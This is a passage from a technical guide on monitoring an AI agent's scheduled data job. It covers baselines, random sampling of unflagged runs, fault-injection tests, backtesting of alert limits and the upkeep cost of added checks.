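1. Find a cause outside the numbers, such as a recorded decision to add a feed.
2. Compare the next five to ten runs with their sources by hand.
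3. Build a new baseline from those runs, with a start date, and keep the old one.
4. Apply the new limits to past failures, to make sure they would still catch them.

The first step matters most because if feed 7 stayed broken for two weeks, the row count would settle at about 29 and look like a new normal. An owner who can't find a reason for the change should keep the old baseline and leave the alert open.

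Monitoring tools need a person's input for this decision. AWS asks users to acknowledge or reject each anomaly. Elementary, a data monitoring tool, lets owners exclude past results by date or by value. Excluding confirmed failures by date is safe, but a rule that excludes every count below 10 would also remove genuinely quiet days, and the next one would cause a false alarm.

### Reading runs that no check flagged

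Someone also needs to read a random sample of the runs that passed, because flagged runs don't reveal the failures that the checks miss. If a share p of the passing runs are bad, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the owner reads n passing runs and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate among passing runs is below about 3/n.

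| Unflagged runs read, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 156 (three a week for a year) | 1.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the sample contains one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

Reading three runs a week is reasonable for one owner, since at ten minutes each it would take the same half hour that Wu spent looking at output. That is probably too few to measure how many failures the checks miss. If 1% of runs fail and the checks catch 70% of those failures, about 0.3% of unflagged runs are bad, and someone who read 300 unflagged runs would have about a 40% chance of finding no bad ones.

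The limit also applies only to the group the sample came from. If a company reads 260 runs a year from 40 jobs, it reads only six or seven per job. Even if all the runs it reads from one job are good, that job could be failing more than a third of the time. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-risk uses more heavily. Likewise, the company should read more runs from the jobs that could do the most damage and calculate a separate limit for them.

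The 3/n formula assumes that the reader notices every failure. If the reader notices only 70%, the limit rises to about 4.3/n. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology lab, Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people easily become complacent when an agent is right most of the time. They argue that reviewers need to understand the system, see what it did, have control over it and be able to intervene in time.

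For the recall job, the reader therefore needs the stored feeds and the table as well as the digest, because today's digest looks fine on its own. The reader should count the notices in each feed before looking at the agent's total, and should have the authority to stop the next run.

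## Testing whether the checks catch failures

If a check has never raised an alert, the job may not have failed or the check may be broken, and waiting is a slow way to find out which. Suppose a fault affects one run in 200. Over half a year of weekday runs, a broken check for that fault will raise no alerts, but a working one also has about a 52% chance of raising none.

### 67 checks that tested nothing

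In Wu's system, a program ran hundreds of checks every day. It looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran empty code for those checks, got no error and recorded a pass. The 67 were about 8% of the 827 checks the system had by June.

Before relying on a new check, Wu deliberately breaks what it is supposed to test, confirms that the check fails, and then undoes the damage. One new check kept passing, and investigating it led Wu to the 67. The same rule also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and matched their own text.

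A check can also run without error and still not flag the fault it is meant to catch. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe an agent at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts figures from datasheets for electronic components. One check searched the datasheet for each extracted value. In three audited runs, it failed to find 17 of 84 values but raised no flag, because it flags only errors in the search itself. The live rules never fired on the 14 jobs where they could have. A person reading traces found both of the silent failures that Ye and Lin report.

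### Seven faults for the recall job

Deliberately introducing faults to see how a system responds is called fault injection. The recall job needs at least these seven tests:

| Fault | How to introduce it | Check that should fire | Time after the scheduled start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feed is missing | Make feed 7's address stop answering | Readable feeds: 11 of 12 | 1 to 5 minutes, after the retries |
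| A feed is old | Serve feed 7's response from last week | Freshness: the newest notice is over 72 hours old | Under 1 minute |
| An error page arrives as data | Serve a saved error page with the status 200 | Structure: the response is not a feed | Under 1 minute |
| The date format changes | Write 2026-12-04 as 04/12/2026 | Structure: the date does not match the declared format | Under 1 minute |
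| The final write fails | Return identifiers for the rows, then cancel the transaction | Read-back check: the rows do not exist | About 12 minutes |
| The digest is yesterday's | Replace the draft with yesterday's text | Repeated phrases and notice numbers | About 6 minutes, before posting |
| The job does not run | Remove its entry from the scheduler | Heartbeat | 30 minutes |

A test passes only if the named check fires and the alert reaches the owner. Losing feed 7 also lowers the row count, so a row-count alert could hide a broken feed check. Repeating the test with feed 8 avoids this because it had only 3 notices, too few for their loss to trigger the row-count alert.

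Small variations can expose other gaps. If someone deletes feed 7 from the job's own list, a check that compares feeds read with feeds requested will report 11 of 11 and pass, so the expected number, 12, has to come from outside that list. Yesterday's copy of feed 7 would pass the 72-hour limit, and only a limit on the feed's new notices would catch it. With the changed date, a program might read 4 December as 12 April. If the table writer and the checking program share date conversion code, both will make this mistake and the dates will match.

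The failed write also shows a problem with the order of steps. The wrapper posts the digest before the read-back check, so the staff could receive a digest about rows that don't exist. Running the first query before posting the digest would fix this.

Past incidents are a good source of further tests. Tu and colleagues mention one at Google, where a program that recorded the age of web pages switched from days to hours, so an age of 30 became 720.

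### Running the tests on copies

The test job should read stored feeds from a small local server, write to a copy of the table and post to a private channel. It also needs its own heartbeat address and a login that can't reach the real table or the staff's channel. Without that login restriction, one wrong setting could send the staff a false digest. Test runs need a label in the run records so that they can be kept out of the baseline.

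The owner also has to confirm that each fault took effect, because a check that raises no alert when the fault changed nothing is working correctly. In 118 of the 2,100 runs in which Kaynar and colleagues planned a fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. In another 84 runs, a fault meant to shorten a result changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row.

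Quiet faults deserve the most attention because agents miss them more often. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models and planted at most one fault in each. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where a tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% where it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool call had worked. The write test creates a quiet fault by cancelling the transaction after returning identifiers, because refusing permission would give the agent an error to report.

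The tests should also include fault-free runs, because agents vary from run to run. In Kraishan's trials, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, the figure was 59.6%, too small a drop to show that the timeout did any harm. Removing a tool lowered it to 39.9%, a clear effect. For the recall job, the test that prevents the job from running needs no agent, so three fault-free runs and three runs of each of the other faults would take 21 agent runs and cost about $5.50.

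Each test's trace and source responses are worth keeping. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs with the same fault and outcome can differ in whether the agent later saw information that contradicted the fault. Stored responses also let the owner repeat the same fault after a repair, which is how *AgentCheck* (2026) tests whether a fix worked.

Copies can't show whether the live alerts work, so the owner can let the real job finish normally and withhold its success signal once. The staff still get a correct digest, and the owner should get an alert at 06:30. *Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of recovery methods, recommends using fault injection to test alerts and response plans, starting with a small part of the system and having a way to undo the change.

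### How much a planted fault proves

Ye and Lin planted 50 silent failures by removing the tools an agent needed to read a datasheet or cross-check its answer, while keeping the answer correct. Checking the answers found none of them. Two rules that looked for missing tool calls found all 50, but the faults had removed exactly the calls the rules looked for, so the result was built into the test, as Ye and Lin acknowledge.

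They then left the tools working but made them return either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. The two rules can't detect either fault. In 100 such runs, the agents usually declined to answer, but they did answer in 8, and all 8 answers were wrong.

*Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (Shaik, Sultana and Shaik, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulated data pipeline. The simulation merged the customer records of two invented companies, with faults planted in 5,904 of 319,606 records. The checks caught 99.5% to 100% of each kind of fault that had its own rule and flagged none of the clean records. No rule covered swapped first and last names, and the checks flagged only 17 of the 755 records with that fault, all because of a second fault. Five records with a missing name escaped because swapping the names had moved the other name into the empty field.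 Testing two faults together can therefore reveal failures that separate tests miss.

Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that the high rates mainly confirm that they wrote the rules correctly. This is still useful, since Wu's 67 checks would have failed such a test, but the rates don't predict how many future failures the rules will catch.

Small changes to values are a harder test. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) altered single values in computer tasks, for example by moving a date or scaling an amount. Of 17,857 altered runs, 5,929 (33%) passed every check. Many of the original checks only tested whether the values within a run agreed with each other. Without comparisons to known correct answers, the checks for a typical task caught none of the alterations. Today's recall run would also pass a check that only tests for agreement, since its digest and table agree.

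### Backtesting on stored runs

Backtesting means applying a check to stored runs as if each were new. The limits for each run must come only from earlier runs, because the owner would not have had the later ones. Here is a backtest of the t-based row limits, starting after ten runs:

| Run tested | Runs used for the limits | Limits | Rows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 to 10 | 32.0 to 49.8 | 41 | Pass |
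| 12 | 1 to 11 | 32.7 to 49.1 | 39 | Pass |
| 13 | 1 to 12 | 32.9 to 48.6 | 42 | Pass |
| 14 | 1 to 13 | 33.4 to 48.3 | 43 | Pass |
| 15 (today) | 1 to 14 | 33.8 to 48.2 | 29 | Flagged |

The check caught the one failure and raised no false alarms, but this is very little evidence. With only four good runs, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence). The share of failures caught is just as uncertain when there are few failures:

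| Failures caught | 95% range for the true share |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 3% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

These ranges assume the runs are independent. Ye and Lin's rules raised no flags on 207 clean runs, which would put the false alarm rate below 1.4% if they were. But the runs covered only 25 different facts, and counting by fact raises the limit to about 11%. Likewise, three recall runs that fail because of one broken server should count as one failure.

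Shaik and colleagues also backtested limits on simulated hourly updates. They used the first 24 of 120 batches to learn how often an update normally left a contact's email address blank. In batch 83 they blanked every address, and the program held the batch. None of the other 95 batches after the baseline period raised an alarm, but with so few batches, the false alarm rate could still be about 3%. The fault was also easy to catch, because no normal batch had more than 7.7% of its addresses blank.

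An owner with few real failures can test a check by planting faults in stored runs, without running the agent again. Suppose we subtract 12 rows, feed 7's usual number, from each of the 14 good recall runs, and calculate the limits each time from the other 13. The row-count check flags all 14. If we subtract feed 8's 3 rows instead, it flags only 1, so the row count can't replace the feed check.

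Two mistakes can make a backtest misleading. One is to score a setting on the same runs used to choose it. If the owner tries 20 settings and keeps the best one, its score will be too high, so the owner needs to test it on other runs. Likewise, if the owner used planted faults to choose the limits, the final test needs different ones. The other mistake is to assume that every past run nobody flagged was good. Some apparent false alarms may be failures that nobody noticed, so the owner should inspect each one before counting it as a false alarm.

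### Wu's audit of 15 incidents

For each of the first 15 incidents in the June study, Wu asked whether the checks already in place could have caught it, why they had not, and whether the checks added afterwards would block the same kind of failure.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Earlier checks could have caught it fully | 0 of 15 |
| Earlier checks gave a partial warning | 2 of 15 |
| Later checks block at least half of the same kind of failure | 13 of 15 |
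| The checks had missed it because nobody had considered that kind of problem | 12 of 15 |

Running the existing checks more carefully would not have helped with the 12 incidents in the last row, which helps explain why such checks stop old failures better than new ones.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The audit left out any failure that the checks caught immediately, so it can't show how many failures the earlier checks prevented.

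The 13 of 15 figure is also uncertain. Even if the incidents were a random sample, the true share could range from about 60% to 98%. More importantly, Wu and Claude, who ran the system and wrote the checks, also judged whether the checks would work. In a separate exercise, they introduced 16 faults, ten copied from known incidents and six aimed at suspected gaps. The checks caught all 16, but only after the first attempt exposed gaps and led to new checks.

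Other operators would need to repeat the audit on their own systems, count the failures that checks caught early, and have outsiders judge the results. The retailer can do a small version of this by asking a colleague who did not write the checks to choose a fault and keep it secret until the test is over.

### The cost of each extra check

Every new check adds false alarms and can also stop working. If each check had a 2% chance of failing unnoticed in a year, an owner with ten checks would have an 18% chance of losing at least one, and an owner with 800 would lose about 16.

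A repair can also do more damage than the original fault. Wu once added a helper program to retry failed steps, but the way it passed on error codes silently stopped twenty other scripts partway through. The program that kept duplicating a cron entry also began as a safeguard.

Wu now tries to remove an equivalent mechanism before adding a new one. In the five weeks after Wu adopted this rule, removals of duplicate parts outnumbered new checks, and incidents became less frequent. Wu cautions that the decline may have other causes.

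The owner can find checks that add little by switching off one at a time in the test copy and repeating the seven faults. If the remaining checks still catch every fault in time, the one switched off may be unnecessary, although it could still catch a fault outside the seven. Shaik and colleagues switched off all their data checks at once. About 1,000 records per run then failed to load, which an operator would have noticed. Another 39 to 55 sales records per run loaded with the sale stage blank and without an error. Checks that catch silent losses like these are the ones to keep.

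The tests should run again after every change to the job or its checks, and perhaps once a month otherwise. The tests can also fail silently, so the test job needs a heartbeat, and the owner should know how many test alerts to expect each time. If seven faults produce only six alerts, either a check or a test is broken.
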